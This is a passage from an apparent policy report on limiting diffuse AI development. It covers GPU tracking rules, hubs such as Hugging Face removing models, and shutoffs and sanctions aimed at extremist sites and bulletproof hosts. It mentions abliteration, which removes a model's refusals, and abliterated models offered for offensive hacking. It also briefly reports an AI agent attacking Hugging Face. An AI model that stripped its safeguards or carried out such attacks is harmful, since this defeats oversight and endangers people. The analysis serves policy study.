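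Nvidia has since begun a version of its own. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that on November 30, three days before Huang's hearing, the company said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software estimates location partly from communication delays and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those GPUs are well under 1% of the world's AI compute, but Nvidia can enforce the requirement by refusing future orders. This is an example of an enabler tightening its checks while Congress was still deciding whether to require it to.

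### Which sellers the new rules would bind

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, is close to becoming law. A House committee approved it 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

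*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) contains a version of the Act, although the final text may differ. Within a year, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism could be pings, inspections or statements from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. The department could also record each chip's location and current user, and require sellers to supply that information. These rules would bind chip designers, exporters and resellers abroad, including a Malaysian company that sells a used H100 to a buyer in Malaysia.

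The inspections may be easy to prepare for. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill provides for "periodic" visits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could arrange the warehouse beforehand.

The exclusions matter more for diffuse developers. Huizenga's text doesn't apply to chips inside the United States or to chips that their makers don't design or market for data centres. It also states that it doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware. The Senate Banking Committee's published text of the GAIN AI Act, a separate bill meant to give American buyers priority for advanced chips, has a similar exclusion for chips not aimed at data centres. A student in Ohio could buy eight gaming cards, or eight H100s, without appearing in any record the Chip Security Act creates.

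Governments can control gaming cards. The United States brought the RTX 4090 under export licensing when it updated its chip controls in October 2023 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Confirms New US Controls Will Affect Some of Its Chips, Products*, 2023). The card's total processing performance (TPP) is about 5,300, above the cut-off of 4,800. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers a slightly slower card, the RTX 4090 D, which fell below the cut-off. The licence rule applied only to exporters, so shops in America and Europe could still sell the original to anyone.

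Requiring domestic shops to check buyers would be possible but wasteful. If each check cost $10, covering sales of 35 million cards a year would cost $350 million, and nearly all the buyers would be gamers. Limiting the rule to cards with at least 24 gigabytes of memory would sharply reduce the number of checks, but buyers could turn to shared-memory desktops, which are ordinary computers with a lot of memory.

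The secondhand market would be even harder. Since 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required American online marketplaces to verify the identity of people who make at least 200 sales totaling $5,000 or more in a year. The law was written to catch sellers of stolen and counterfeit goods, so its identity checks don't cover buyers, and someone selling an old gaming computer falls far below the threshold. Lawmakers could extend the checks to buyers of large cards, but many sales would then probably move to classified ads and cash.

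Rules on sales cannot control the cards that people already own. Location software could be added to existing data-centre chips, because their owners want support and future supplies from Nvidia. The owner of a used RTX 3090 needs neither and can keep the old driver and run a model offline, so the controllable share of that person's compute in the leverage formula is zero.

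## Removing models from hosting platforms

Someone who owns a gaming card still needs a model to run on it, and most people get one from a model hub. Hugging Face is the largest hub for open-weight models. Civitai specialises in image models, and developers use GitHub mainly for the code that goes with a model. If these few companies refuse to host a model, it becomes much harder to find, though existing copies still circulate.

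### What a hub does besides storing files

Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for the nonprofit AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026). Developers who upload a public model there get free bandwidth. If each of Chroma1-Base's 43,404 downloads in one month was a full 18-gigabyte copy, Hugging Face sent out about 780 terabytes. At an assumed price of 5 cents a gigabyte, that bandwidth would have cost the model's developer, Lodestone Rock, about $39,000.

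Users find models through search, tags and rankings. A model's page typically has a description, a file history and a discussion board, and often instructions for running the model. The page for Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, for example, lists the folders where users of the image program ComfyUI should put each file. Many programs can also fetch a model from Hugging Face by name, so they stop working if the model disappears. Developers build a reputation through download counts and followers, and they lose both if the hub closes their account.

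Hugging Face also runs models for people. Its "Spaces" are small web apps that let visitors try a model in a browser for free, without installing anything. The company rents out GPUs too, from $0.60 an hour, so it supplies compute as well as hosting. Someone who has downloaded a model no longer needs the hub, but a Space's users need it every time, so removing the Space stops all of them at once, except those who can run the model elsewhere.

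### Why hubs remove models

Copyright law gives hubs a strong reason to act. An American hub is largely safe from copyright liability for what its users upload if it promptly removes infringing material when the owner complains. GitHub publishes the complaints it receives and lets uploaders contest them. In March 2023 Meta sent GitHub a complaint about a script for downloading LLaMA, a language model whose weights had leaked. GitHub took the script down, but the weights kept circulating.

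The law on tools for making sexual deepfakes has been patchier. In June 2026, sharing such images without consent was illegal in the United States and Britain, but neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. Britain had passed one but not yet implemented it. That month the European Parliament approved a ban, starting December 2, 2026, on AI systems designed to make these images and on systems without reasonable safeguards against making them.

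Hubs' own rules go further than the law. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent, and models designed to break into computers or write malicious code. Uploaders must reduce the risk of misuse beforehand, and Hugging Face can delete the content or suspend the accounts of users who break the rules (ConductAtlas, *Hugging Face content policy*). Anyone can report a model, which opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*.

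These rules are hard to apply consistently because a model can have many uses. Protect AI, a security company, scans files on Hugging Face for code that would attack the downloader's computer, but these scans don't reveal what a model will write or draw. Hugging Face said in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it considers each context separately. The results can look arbitrary, as in 404 Media's 2023 report *Hugging Face removes singing AI models of Xi but not of Biden*.

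Hubs also respond to outside pressure. Payment companies pushed Civitai to change its rules, and Hugging Face has removed models after journalists sent it links. After the AI Forensics study, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission and two French authorities (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). US Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to the company to ask how many deepfake tools it had found and removed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

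A free model earns its hub almost nothing directly, so *v* is close to zero and even a small expected penalty should lead the hub to delete it. Hugging Face has been less cautious than this suggests, probably because it had little reason to expect a penalty and because developers value a hub that accepts most of what they make. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for the company. Nvidia may be more cautious because it needs export licences from the US government, which gives officials a way to pressure it that they didn't have with an independent Hugging Face.

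### What happened after removals

GPT-4chan was an early test of removing a model from a hosting platform. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open-weight language model on years of posts from a 4chan message board known for racism, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. The company first restricted access, then disabled downloads. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,000 times, and copies stayed available elsewhere.

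The largest documented removal began in May 2025, when Civitai banned models of real people. It cited payment processors and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Most of these models were LoRAs, small add-on files that let an image model draw a particular person or style. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich found that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

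Users had started saving the files before the deletions. By July they had put over 5,000 on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. They disguised the models with names such as "Test model" and built a separate website where people could find a deleted model's new address. Hundreds of people joined the effort on Discord, and some shared software for moving models in batches. Storage was no obstacle, because all 50,000 models, at an assumed 200 megabytes each, would take up 10 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

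The 5,000 copies are at most a tenth of what Civitai deleted. More may have survived, since the count leaves out private collections and other sites, and the archivists were still working. But the models that reappeared were harder to find by chance, because searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name no longer found them.

Hugging Face could have blocked many of these uploads. Civitai identifies each file by its SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, and Wagner and Cetinic had a list of the hashes. A hub can automatically check new files against such a list. But changing a single number in a model changes its hash, so this check only stops people who don't alter the file.

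Removals that depend on journalists' lists miss many models. After Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* in July 2025, Hugging Face deleted some of the models its reporters had identified. A year later, Transformer found that most of the users it had identified still seemed to have accounts, though some or all of their content was gone. It also found many similar tools, including more than a dozen, all from one user, that targeted people in and around politics.

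Hugging Face also left similar models up when it removed one for hacking. In early October 2026 it took down a version of GLM 5.3 whose uploader advertised it as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration strips out a model's tendency to refuse requests. In September, Anthropic had found that GLM 5.3 could write working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In November, Stokel-Walker found another abliterated GLM 5.3 from the same uploader still on the site, along with other people's models for offensive hacking. Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models with "abliterated" or similar tags in July, and it didn't explain why it had removed the one in October.

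Even a model's own publisher can struggle to withdraw it. Microsoft released the image model Mage-Flow in July 2026 and soon took it off Hugging Face. Another user then uploaded an unmodified copy, citing Microsoft's MIT licence on the *Mage-Flow* mirror's page. That licence lets anyone redistribute the files, so Microsoft had little legal ground to object.

### Civitai's block on British users

A hub can also keep a model online but block users from a particular country. Civitai blocked visitors from the United Kingdom at 11:59 pm UTC on July 24, 2025. It blamed the Online Safety Act in a notice that a forum user copied into *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. Civitai objected to biometric age checks, complex legal risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said it had looked into complying and decided that it wasn't feasible.

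The Act allows fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a small company could easily expect to lose more from a fine than it earned in Britain. Civitai therefore de-risked by dropping all its British users, including those who only wanted models for drawing landscapes.

The block inconvenienced those users more than it limited their access. They could use a virtual private network to appear to be in another country, or download many of the same models from Hugging Face. Ofcom (2025), the regulator that enforces the Act, said in October that it would still keep sites that had restricted British users on its watchlist.

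### Why removal does not recall copies

A hub can delete its own copy of a model, but not the copies on other people's computers. Suppose *n* people have downloaded a model and each has a chance *q* of keeping it and being willing to share it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one will share it is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found nearly 35,000 deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total, or about 430 each. If only 1% of the people who download a model would share it, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of 430 downloaders would do so after the hub removed it. If the hub removed it after 20 downloads, the chance would be 18%. Checking models at upload should therefore work much better than waiting for complaints.

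People who want to share a large file without a hub often use BitTorrent. The program splits the file into pieces, and each downloader collects them from "seeders", people who already have the whole file. Nobody has to pay for a central server, and there is no central copy that a government could order deleted. However, the file is available only while the people online have all the pieces between them.

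Pirate Face offers torrents of models from Hugging Face and advertises them as impossible to take down. So far, even some of its trending models have few seeders.

| Model | Size | Seeders | Downloads on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 | 252 million |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 | 7.3 million |
| Ternary-Bonsai-2-27B | 54 GB | 1 | 1.9 million |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 | 497,000 |

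If DeepSeek's one seeder uploaded at 100 megabits a second over a home connection, sending one copy would take 17 hours. But few people have a reason to seed a model while Hugging Face still offers it, and more would probably volunteer if Hugging Face removed it.

LibreAGI, a members-only torrent archive, tries to prepare for the removal of models from hosting platforms. Members earn four times the usual credit for seeding a model when theirs is the only copy, according to *LibreAGI* (2026). At the end of November the archive listed 33 models, 23 of them abliterated, and all the originals were still on Hugging Face.

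Both services are meant to outlast Hugging Face, but for now they depend on it. Pirate Face accepts only models already on Hugging Face, and LibreAGI requires its files to match a public Hugging Face original. A model that Hugging Face rejected at the start would have to spread some other way. One option is ModelScope, a hub that the Chinese company Alibaba runs and that American officials cannot easily pressure.

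### How much removal reduces use

Downloads are heavily concentrated on a small number of models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) used Hugging Face's full download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that 2,875 models, about 0.15% of the 1.88 million on the site, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. The less popular half, about a million models, accounted for only 2.4%.

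This suggests that most people take what is popular and easy to find, so delisting a model should greatly reduce casual use. The evidence is indirect, because the most popular models are mostly lawful and nobody has tested the effect of delisting them. Automated software also inflates the counts for some old models. A hub may also have to find and delete repackaged versions of a model, not just the original. In the year to August 2025, the most popular publisher of new models was lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models.

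The AI Forensics study gives a better idea of how much convenience matters. Bouchaud set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests but produced no images. Although nobody advertised them as sexual, they received 1,081 different requests in a week. About 73% were sexual, and 83% of those, or roughly 650, were requests to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Many of these users probably wouldn't have gone to the trouble of installing a model at home.

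Suppose 1,000 people would use a harmful model while it is on a hub, 950 of them casual users and 50 determined ones. If removal stops 90% of the casual users and 10% of the determined ones, the number of users falls by 86% to 140, but 45 of the 50 determined users still have the model. Removal would prevent most of the harm from sexual deepfakes, since casual users do a lot of it. It would help much less against cyberattacks, where a few skilled people can do most of the damage.

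### Hubs as gatekeepers and as libraries

The case for pressing hubs is that there are few of them and they can act quickly. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that soon after Civitai's ban, its rival Tensor.Art also restricted pornographic and celebrity models, and the people who made these models began to run out of easy places to put them. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Stokel-Walker that criminals could strip a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering stripped models to everyone is very different.

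Hubs can probably also check more than they do. Hugging Face has reportedly said that it is technically unable to filter prompts or scan outputs across its whole site. But in August 2026, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and identifies those that can undress people (*Unmoderated by Design*, 2026). A hub could remove those Spaces without reading anyone's prompts.

But hubs also supply models for a great deal of lawful work, some of which needs models that don't refuse. When an AI agent attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company's security team first tried a leading American model, but its guardrails interfered. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that the team investigated the attack with GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, says the tool only makes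 a model answer questions. A hub that deleted every abliterated model would take them away from security researchers as well as criminals.

Diffuse developers also supply much of Hugging Face's library. In the year to August 2025, models made by unaffiliated users and international or online groups accounted for 58% of downloads of new models from the site. If the company responded to pressure as banks did, by dropping everyone it couldn't easily check, it would lose many of the developers who make it useful.

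Removal can also make developers harder to identify if they move to a platform like LibreAGI. Hugging Face has at least an email address for someone who uploads a model, while LibreAGI doesn't ask its members for one and says it never stores their IP addresses.

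## Infrastructure shutoffs of extremist sites

Model hubs and torrent archives, like other websites, depend on suppliers. Since 2017 some website suppliers have cut off extremist sites, usually after a shooting, a violent rally or a harassment campaign. These cases provide unusually detailed evidence of how fast a determined group can replace the services it loses.

### The layers under a website

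A domain registrar leases a site its name and keeps it listed in the internet's directory. A hosting company runs the servers that store the pages, and a content delivery network keeps copies around the world so the pages load faster. Protection companies filter out distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which attackers send so much fake traffic that real visitors can't get through. Carriers move the data between networks. The largest carriers, called Tier-1, can reach every other network without paying for the connection.

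*On the Infrastructure Providers That Support Misinformation Websites* (Han, Kumar and Durumeric, 2022) traces the suppliers of 440 misinformation and hate sites. The table's count of carriers comes from *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023), a University of Cambridge study of the harassment forum Kiwi Farms.

| Layer | Number of suppliers | Difficulty of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | 47 served the 440 sites | Low: a transfer can take minutes |
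| Hosting and content delivery | 90 networks served the 440 sites | Low if the operator has a backup |
| DDoS protection | Few can stop large attacks | Higher: up to $1,000 a month |
| Tier-1 carriers | About 15 worldwide | High only if most of them refuse |

GoDaddy registered 42% of the sites' domain names, and Cloudflare, which combines content delivery with DDoS protection, served 34% of the sites. Those shares alone don't make either company a chokepoint, because a customer who leaves can use another provider. Cloudflare is harder to replace than GoDaddy because it protects sites for free and can absorb far larger attacks than most competitors. In Han and colleagues' comparison of free plans, Cloudflare had a capacity of 67 terabits per second, while the Russian company DDoS-Guard covered attacks of up to 1.5 terabits per second.

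Losing protection against attacks hurts a site only if somebody attacks it. Hate sites can expect attacks, and Vu and colleagues note that a teenager with $10 can hire someone to launch one. A government that persuaded a protection company to drop such a site would therefore rely on other people to commit a crime.

### The Daily Stormer, 2017

Andrew Anglin's neo-Nazi blog, the Daily Stormer, promoted the August 2017 rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, where a man drove a car into counter-protesters and killed Heather Heyer. After Anglin published articles mocking the victims, GoDaddy gave the blog 24 hours to find another registrar. Anglin moved it to Google, where transfers typically took 20 minutes or less, according to Fortune's *Daily Stormer Moves to Google Dumped by GoDaddy* (2017). Gizmodo's *GoDaddy Gives Daily Stormer 24 Hours to Live* (2017) recorded the move at 1:30 pm and Google's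 decision to cancel the registration at 2:20 pm.

Cloudflare dropped the blog on August 16. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was the blog's claim that Cloudflare secretly supported its ideology. A Russian registrar withdrew a replacement domain name, and by August 20 Namecheap had withdrawn another (SiliconANGLE, 2017). Anglin soon found a new protection company, BitMitigate, but kept losing domain names. *Bad Gateway* (Squire, 2023) counts 16 moves in four years.

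The blog was never gone for long, because Anglin also kept a copy on the dark web, which requires a special browser such as Tor. On the open web, it was unreliable for more than two years, until Anglin found stable hosting with VanwaTech and a Russian registrar, R01.

Squire estimated the blog's popularity from two public rankings. In Cisco's Umbrella ranking, which is based on how often computers look up a domain name, the blog had fallen to a quarter or less of its former level by late November 2017. Alexa, which relied on people who had installed its browser extension, ranked some of the replacement addresses nearly as high as the original. By 2020 the blog was doing poorly in both rankings. Neither ranking counts visitors, so they show a serious decline but not its exact size.

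### 8chan, 2019

In 2019 the perpetrators of three mass shootings posted manifestos on 8chan, an anonymous message board. After the third, in El Paso, Texas, Cloudflare withdrew its protection and the registrar Tucows cancelled the domain name. 8chan's administrators turned to BitMitigate and its parent company, Epik, and had the site back online within a day.

Epik rented servers from Voxility. Vice's *The Far Right's Internet Protector Goes Down After Taking in 8chan* reports that Voxility banned Epik and BitMitigate from its network when it learned what they were hosting. Epik dropped 8chan after two days. The Daily Stormer, which also used BitMitigate, was offline that Monday too, according to Fortune's *Why Is 8chan Still Online* (2019).

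The administrators relaunched 8chan as 8kun in November 2019, about three months after the shutoff. 8chan had reached 886th on Alexa in March 2019, but this was just after the Christchurch shooting, when interest was unusually high. 8kun never came close to that rank, and in the year after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol it was outside the top million on most days.

8chan had recovered much better from an earlier shutoff. In January 2015 a registrar cancelled its domain name because the site hosted child sexual abuse images, but let the owner redirect visitors to a new address. Squire found that 8chan regained its old ranking in less than a month. This suggests that much of the damage in 2019 came from visitors not knowing where the site had gone.

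### Parler, 2021

Parler was a social network that presented itself as a right-wing alternative to Twitter. In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Apple and Google removed its app from their stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline for about a month, then returned on a little-known host, Beelastic.

A service that people use mainly on their phones also relies on app stores, which very few companies run. Han and colleagues did not measure Parler's audience after its return, so the case is better evidence of how fast a large service can find a new host than of how many users it keeps.

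### Kiwi Farms, 2022

Members of the forum Kiwi Farms harass people they dislike, many of them transgender or disabled, and publish their personal details. For years, suppliers dropped the forum without much effect on its activity. Hundreds of server-rental companies banned it between 2014 and 2019. In 2021 its registrar, DreamHost, gave the operator 14 days to find a new registrar, which was enough time to do so.

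In August 2022 a forum member falsely told police that a Canadian trans activist had committed murders, and armed officers went to the activist's home. The activist began a Twitter campaign on August 22 to make Cloudflare drop the forum. Cloudflare resisted at first, then dropped it on September 3, citing an "immediate threat to human life". DDoS-Guard took over and dropped the forum two days later. A third protection company, DiamWall, and the provider of one of the forum's replacement addresses both dropped it on September 15.

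Kiwi Farms was completely down from September 19 to 26. It went down again from October 23 to 29, after the Tier-1 carrier Zayo blocked it. Three other Tier-1 carriers, Lumen, Arelion and GTT, also blocked it at times, either by refusing to list routes to its servers or by discarding data addressed to them. Most of the 15 or so Tier-1 carriers did not block it, so the operator, who posts as Null, could send traffic around the blocks. The forum came back under its original name, hosted by 1776 Solutions, a company Null had also founded.

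### How the Cambridge researchers measured the recovery

The Cambridge researchers had been copying Kiwi Farms' public posts for years before the shutoff. Vu and colleagues used this archive of 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users, along with 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels, 4.6 million posts from a rival forum called Lolcow Farm, and 11,076 tweets from the campaign. They took daily estimates of visits to six of the forum's addresses from Similarweb, a web-traffic measurement company. To test those estimates, they collected over 19 million traffic records on their own servers, grouped them into 30-minute sessions and compared these with Similarweb's count of visits. Similarweb undercounted visits but tracked changes in them well (a correlation of 0.83).

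They then compared the days before and after September 3, from July to December 2022, using a statistic called Cliff's delta. It pairs every earlier day with every later day, then subtracts the share of pairs in which the earlier day was busier from the share in which the later day was. For posts the result was −0.89, which means that, ignoring ties, the later day had fewer posts in about 94% of pairs. The two long outages account for only 15 of the roughly 120 later days, so they can't explain the result on their own.

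Cloudflare's withdrawal cut activity by only about 20% at first, because the forum still worked at a Russian address. It also gave the forum publicity, and searches for its name rose sevenfold while visits jumped for a few days. Each time companies closed one address, visitors moved to another. When every address was down, members talked on Telegram instead. At times in October and November, the forum and its Telegram channels together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. There was no significant move to Lolcow Farm.

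Members returned quickly once the forum was back online. By October 22, which was 25 days after the first recovery, nearly all visits were going to the original address again, but visits, posts, threads and active users were all down by about half from their previous levels.

Vu and colleagues found that about 87% of casual users left, compared with half of the core users. Core users were the 9% of members who had written roughly 80% of the posts. These figures probably overstate the effect of the shutoff, because the baseline appears to include all of the roughly 57,600 people who had posted since 2013, many of whom must have stopped years earlier. The fall in daily activity is more convincing. Core users who stayed wrote about 3 posts a day, down from 3.5, so most of the decline came from people leaving. Nearly 1,500 new users also joined, and for a few weeks their posts were more abusive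 than those of existing members. Nobody measured whether offline harassment fell.

The paper attributes the recovery partly to Null's skill and persistence. Null could restore the forum from his own files, built a replacement for the lost protection, and told members where to find the site. The campaigners also lost interest. Their tweets peaked at nearly 900 a day, fell below 100 within a few weeks, and almost stopped two weeks after that. Arresting Null might have worked better, but he had publicly denounced the crimes that members were accused of, which left police with little to act on.

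Vu and colleagues doubted that a government could do better with court orders. Officials would have to assess the effect of each order and go back to court for the next, so steps that took the companies hours would take months. British experience since then supports this doubt. Kiwi Farms blocked British visitors itself and Ofcom suspended its inquiry, according to Katten's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*. Ofcom's *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) concluded that such a block was the most the regulator could achieve under the Online Safety Act against a different forum based abroad.

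Kiwi Farms moved mainly to the dark web for about two months in 2023, but it survived. *Cutting a Hydra’s Head* (Yen, 2025) describes how Null bought servers, spread them over several countries and wrote a DDoS filter called KiwiFlare. In January 2023, Null announced that no Tier-1 carrier was still blocking the forum. On November 18, 2025, a Cloudflare failure disrupted ChatGPT and X for hours, while Kiwi Farms stayed online.

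### Why other studies find lasting losses

People banned by social media companies seem to lose much more of their audience. In *Does Deplatforming Work?*, Klinenberg (2022) followed 79 far-right video makers with accounts on both YouTube and its smaller rival Bitchute. After a YouTube ban, their Bitchute audience grew by 50% and their weekly Bitcoin income by 30%. But the extra viewers replaced only 5.9% of those lost on YouTube. The extra income replaced about 65% of the lost money, so the few fans who followed were evidently the ones most willing to pay.

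*Bad Gateway* describes a similar loss. The white nationalist Nicholas Fuentes drew tens of thousands of viewers a night on the streaming site DLive. After DLive banned him, he drew only thousands, on a site he had to pay for. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) compared banned influencers with others who were banned later and found that bans reduced the overall online attention they received.

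Some of the disagreement is about what counts as success. Vu and colleagues call the Kiwi Farms campaign a failure because it aimed to close the forum, but they accept that it would look like a success if the aim had been to weaken it. Studies also measure different things. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) measured how much users posted, but not how many people read their posts. It found that users banned from Twitter were five times as active on the alternative network Gettr as a matched group of users.

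The rest of the difference comes from what the target lost. YouTube recommends videos to people who weren't looking for them, and a banned creator can't easily get that exposure elsewhere. A registrar or host doesn't bring a site visitors, so a replacement restores most of what the site lost. Kiwi Farms' members already knew where to go, and Null recovered the original address, but Anglin repeatedly had to tell readers about a new one.

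Losing revenue may do more lasting damage to a site than losing its host. Han and colleagues describe Return of Kings, a men's-rights site that PayPal and most of its advertising partners dropped. Its owner reported that traffic had fallen to half its peak and income to less than a fifth, and he stopped publishing in 2018. Han and colleagues treat this case as anecdotal evidence, and the Daily Stormer kept operating with cryptocurrency donations.

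### What decided recovery

The operators of all four sites wanted to continue. This partly reflects how researchers choose cases. Squire deliberately studied sites whose owners had decided to carry on after losing a supplier, and a site whose owner gives up the same week is unlikely to get a case study. The typical small site is therefore probably easier to close than these four. Yen also thinks most operators lack the skill or determination to copy Null.

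Even a committed operator needs a company willing to serve it, and that company needs to keep its own suppliers. Epik was willing to serve 8chan but could not without Voxility's servers. Pressure on Voxility worked within days, though it also affected customers who had nothing to do with 8chan. Hosts that attract customers by resisting complaints are harder to pressure this way.

Persistence mattered more than the number of companies involved. Registrars kept cancelling the Daily Stormer's domain names before its readers had settled at a new address, and its rankings stayed low. Far more powerful companies, including four Tier-1 carriers, acted against Kiwi Farms, but only for a few months. Advance warning also helped the targets. Reddit restricted a forum for Donald Trump's supporters a year before banning it, and by the time of the ban the members had a busy site of their own.

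### What a published AI model needs

A forum needs its registrar, host, protection company and carrier every day, but a downloaded model can be used without any of them. If Chroma's page had been offline for 15 days, as Kiwi Farms was, about 21,700 downloads would have failed or been delayed (at the rate of 43,404 a month), although people who already had the model could have kept using it.

A model is also easier to put back online than a forum. Null had to move about seven terabytes of Kiwi Farms data, whereas the Chroma model's 18 gigabytes fit on a cheap memory stick. Kiwi Farms also depended heavily on one skilled operator, but any of a model's users can upload it again, even if the developer has lost interest. A substitute host only needs to keep the file up long enough for others to copy it, so the pressure would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted to share it.

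Infrastructure companies have more influence over services built on a model than over the model itself. A website that generates fake nude images from people's photographs needs a domain name, a host, a network carrier and GPUs whenever someone uses it. Shutting it off could drive away many of its casual users, as happened to Kiwi Farms. It might need DDoS protection less than Kiwi Farms did, unless it attracted as many enemies.

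Like Anglin, developers who want an audience for their next model could lose followers if they keep changing addresses. People can keep using an old file, but they have to find the new one. If the site of a torrent archive such as LibreAGI disappeared, its members could go on sharing files they had already found but would have trouble discovering others.

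## Sanctions on criminal hosting firms and crypto exchanges

The operators of Kiwi Farms and the Daily Stormer had to keep looking for companies willing to serve them. Criminals can avoid most of that search by using a bulletproof host, a company that makes its money from customers other hosts drop. These companies ignore complaints and bad publicity, so in 2025 governments began sanctioning several of the largest. The United States had begun sanctioning cryptocurrency exchanges a few years earlier.

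### How a bulletproof host works

Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) traces bulletproof hosting back to the mid-2000s, when hosts kept physical servers in countries with weak cybercrime laws. Customers now mostly rent virtual servers, each part of a larger machine, and move to another when police seize one or security companies block it. They use the servers to control malware, run phishing pages and publish data stolen by ransomware gangs.

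Every server needs an internet address, and hosts often lease addresses in blocks of 256. A network then has to "announce" each block, which tells the rest of the internet where to send traffic for it. Different companies can hold the addresses, announce them and sell the servers. Railnet, a company registered in Kentucky, announced at least 14 blocks leased by Virtualine, a Russia-linked host.

Some of the companies are fronts. In April 2025 someone registered a network in the name of metaspinner net, a real software company in Hamburg that knew nothing about it. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, linked the network to Virtualine and noted that a basic check of public company records could have exposed the fraud. After metaspinner's owner complained, the malicious activity reappeared on Railnet. Hosts also sell through resellers, which puts another company between the host and whoever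 is using the server.

Criminal hosting firms depend on a larger network, called an upstream, to carry their traffic. Recorded Future found that one German company, aurologic, carried traffic for more than a dozen suspect hosts. It carried about half the IP address blocks of Aeza, a large Russian host, and 18 of Railnet's 19. Aurologic's chief executive, Joseph Hofmann, says the company follows German law and acts when the authorities contact it. He told reporters in 2024, "I can kick everyone out", but said the company would eventually have no sales if it did.

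Many of the best-known hosts are based in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. Russia does not tolerate everything these hosts do, however. In April 2025 the FSB, the Russian security service, raided Aeza's headquarters in St Petersburg, and the authorities arrested its founders for their part in running BlackSprut, an online drug market.

American sanctions affect some parts of this arrangement much more than others.

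| Part of the business | What US designation does | What the host can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Leased addresses | Bars Americans from leasing it addresses | Transfer its blocks to a company nobody has listed |
| Front companies | Blocks listed fronts, and any company at least half owned by listed people | Register a new front in someone else's name |
| Resellers | Bars American resellers from dealing with it | Sell through resellers abroad |
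| Home country | Nothing, unless that country cooperates | Keep its servers running there |
| Upstream network | Bars American networks from selling it a connection | Buy one from a network elsewhere |

The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* warns that an American supplier can be liable for a civil penalty even if it didn't know its customer was under sanctions. A German network such as aurologic faces less legal risk. The European Union had not sanctioned Aeza when VSquare, an investigative journalism outlet, reported on the company, so aurologic could argue that it was breaking no law that applied to it. The Treasury could in principle sanction aurologic for supporting Aeza, but that would also hurt aurologic's lawful customers.

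### From Zservers to Media Land

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned the Russian hosting firm Zservers on February 11, 2025. Affiliates of the ransomware gang LockBit had used its servers. The US Treasury named two administrators, Alexander Mishin and Aleksandr Bolshakov, according to The Record's *Russian bulletproof hosting service Zservers sanctioned by US for LockBit coordination*. Britain listed both, along with four other employees and a British front company, XHOST Internet Solutions, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. Dutch police took 127 of the firm's servers offline the same week, so it is hard to tell what the sanctions achieved on their own.

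Aeza is a clearer test because anyone can see in public registries when blocks of IP addresses are transferred. On July 1, 2025, the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, its British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four leaders: Arsenii Penzev, Yurii Bozoyan, Vladimir Gast and Igor Knyazev. Knyazev was running the company while Penzev and Bozoyan were in custody. The table combines the official announcements with observations from Recorded Future and another security company, Silent Push (2025).

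| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
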